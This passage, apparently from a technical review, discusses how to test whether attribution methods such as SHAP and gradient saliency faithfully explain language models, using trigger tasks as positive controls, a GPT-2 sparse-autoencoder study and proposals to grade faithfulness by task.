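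A heat map cannot show that an answer depends on a missing word, because there is no token to highlight. In a study of position bias that included recognising statements about cause and effect, Kamp and colleagues found that attribution methods gave more weight to function words and punctuation when a text contained no such statement. A heat map will always have a highest-scoring token, even if the reason for the answer is that the text contained nothing relevant. Adding the missing word and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test.

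### Trigger tasks as a positive control

Trigger tasks are still useful for checking the measuring procedure. When attributions fail to predict the effect of an intervention, either the attributions are wrong or the procedure could not have detected correct ones. Trigger tasks can help distinguish these two explanations because they are easy and have a known answer.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, had this problem with attributions to a model's internal features instead of its tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converted the internal state of one layer of GPT-2 into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of SST-2 texts from these features, scored the features with SHAP and gradient methods, and altered features one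 at a time to measure the effect on GPT-2. Most of the correlations between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

To test whether the procedure was at fault, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word. For comparison, they added a short clause, "it was" plus a sentiment word, to sentences that had none. They checked whether GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction, and whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed.

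| Measure | Chance level | Sentiment word deleted | Sentiment clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's preference moved as expected | 50% | 77% | 70% |
| A changed feature outscored an unchanged one | 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| Correlation between SHAP scores and the effect of switching features off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Deleting a word changed GPT-2's output in most pairs, so an insensitive output measure can't fully explain why SHAP did barely better than chance. The result for added clauses shows that the procedure can detect a good attribution when there is one. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, with each change too small to stand out.

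The design leaves some doubt about how much of the failure is due to SHAP. First, SHAP explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's preference, and the two models may rely on different features. Second, in the last row of the table, SHAP scored the sentence *after* the edit. If it did so throughout, the deletion test required SHAP to detect traces of a word that was no longer there, much like the beer reviews without "the". A positive control for token attribution can avoid the second problem by scoring the original sentence and deleting the word only to confirm that the output changes. The sentiment word should then rank first. If it does not, there is little point in interpreting the method's scores on harder texts.

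In the same study, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed fairly well with each other on the more complex classifier, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but they mostly failed to predict the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore no substitute for an intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether a list of sentiment words was enough to solve the task. The list classified 62.9 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for their simpler classifier. They had decided beforehand to count a gap of 3 points or less as a near tie, and it is worth setting such a threshold in advance. A bag-of-words model using the whole vocabulary might have closed some of the 13.2-point gap.

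### Grading a method by task

No attribution method is likely to pass every version of such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is unavoidable, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information. It will differ from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. They consider it unproductive to keep collecting counterexamples and would rather know when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

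They propose grading faithfulness by model and task. A method might be faithful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, for example, but not for question answering. They also suggest grading faithfulness for groups of similar inputs, or even single inputs, so that a developer could trust the method on those inputs without having to trust it on all of them. They leave the formal criteria for others to develop.

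The cases support grading an attribution method separately for each model. The gradient norm found planted tokens well in BERT but not in recurrent networks, and it barely beat random scores at finding subjects in Llama. Film reviews are a poor basis for a high grade, though, because many different models would produce the same highlights. A grade should come with the keyword list's score on the same texts and be broken down by type of input, since a method that is reliable on "a gorgeous film" may not be on "not bad".

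### Do results on simple tests carry over?

Real models learn from messier data than planted words and random labels, so an attribution method could fail an artificial test and still work in practice, or the reverse. Kamp and colleagues' study of bias provides some evidence for this. On artificial data, the plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On natural sentences about causes, the most biased methods were integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT, at least on texts that did describe a cause. A developer relying on the artificial results would therefore have avoided the wrong method.

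Other findings held in both experiments. LIME was among the methods least affected by the random starting point of training, and BERT's attributions leaned towards the end of the text. The natural experiment measured bias across three sentences instead of twenty tokens, which may account for some of the differences between the experiments.

Natural datasets lack a known answer against which to check an attribution method. A better option is an artificial test that resembles the intended use, with evidence planted in the developer's own data and the same model and attribution settings. Training the model several times also helps, since a single unusual run made attention look reliable in the beer-review case.

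A failure on the validation task is stronger evidence than a pass, unless extreme conditions explain the failure, as they may for the bracket-matching networks with hand-set weights. A pass justifies trying the method on the real model, where swapping the highlighted word is still the quickest way to check an individual explanation.
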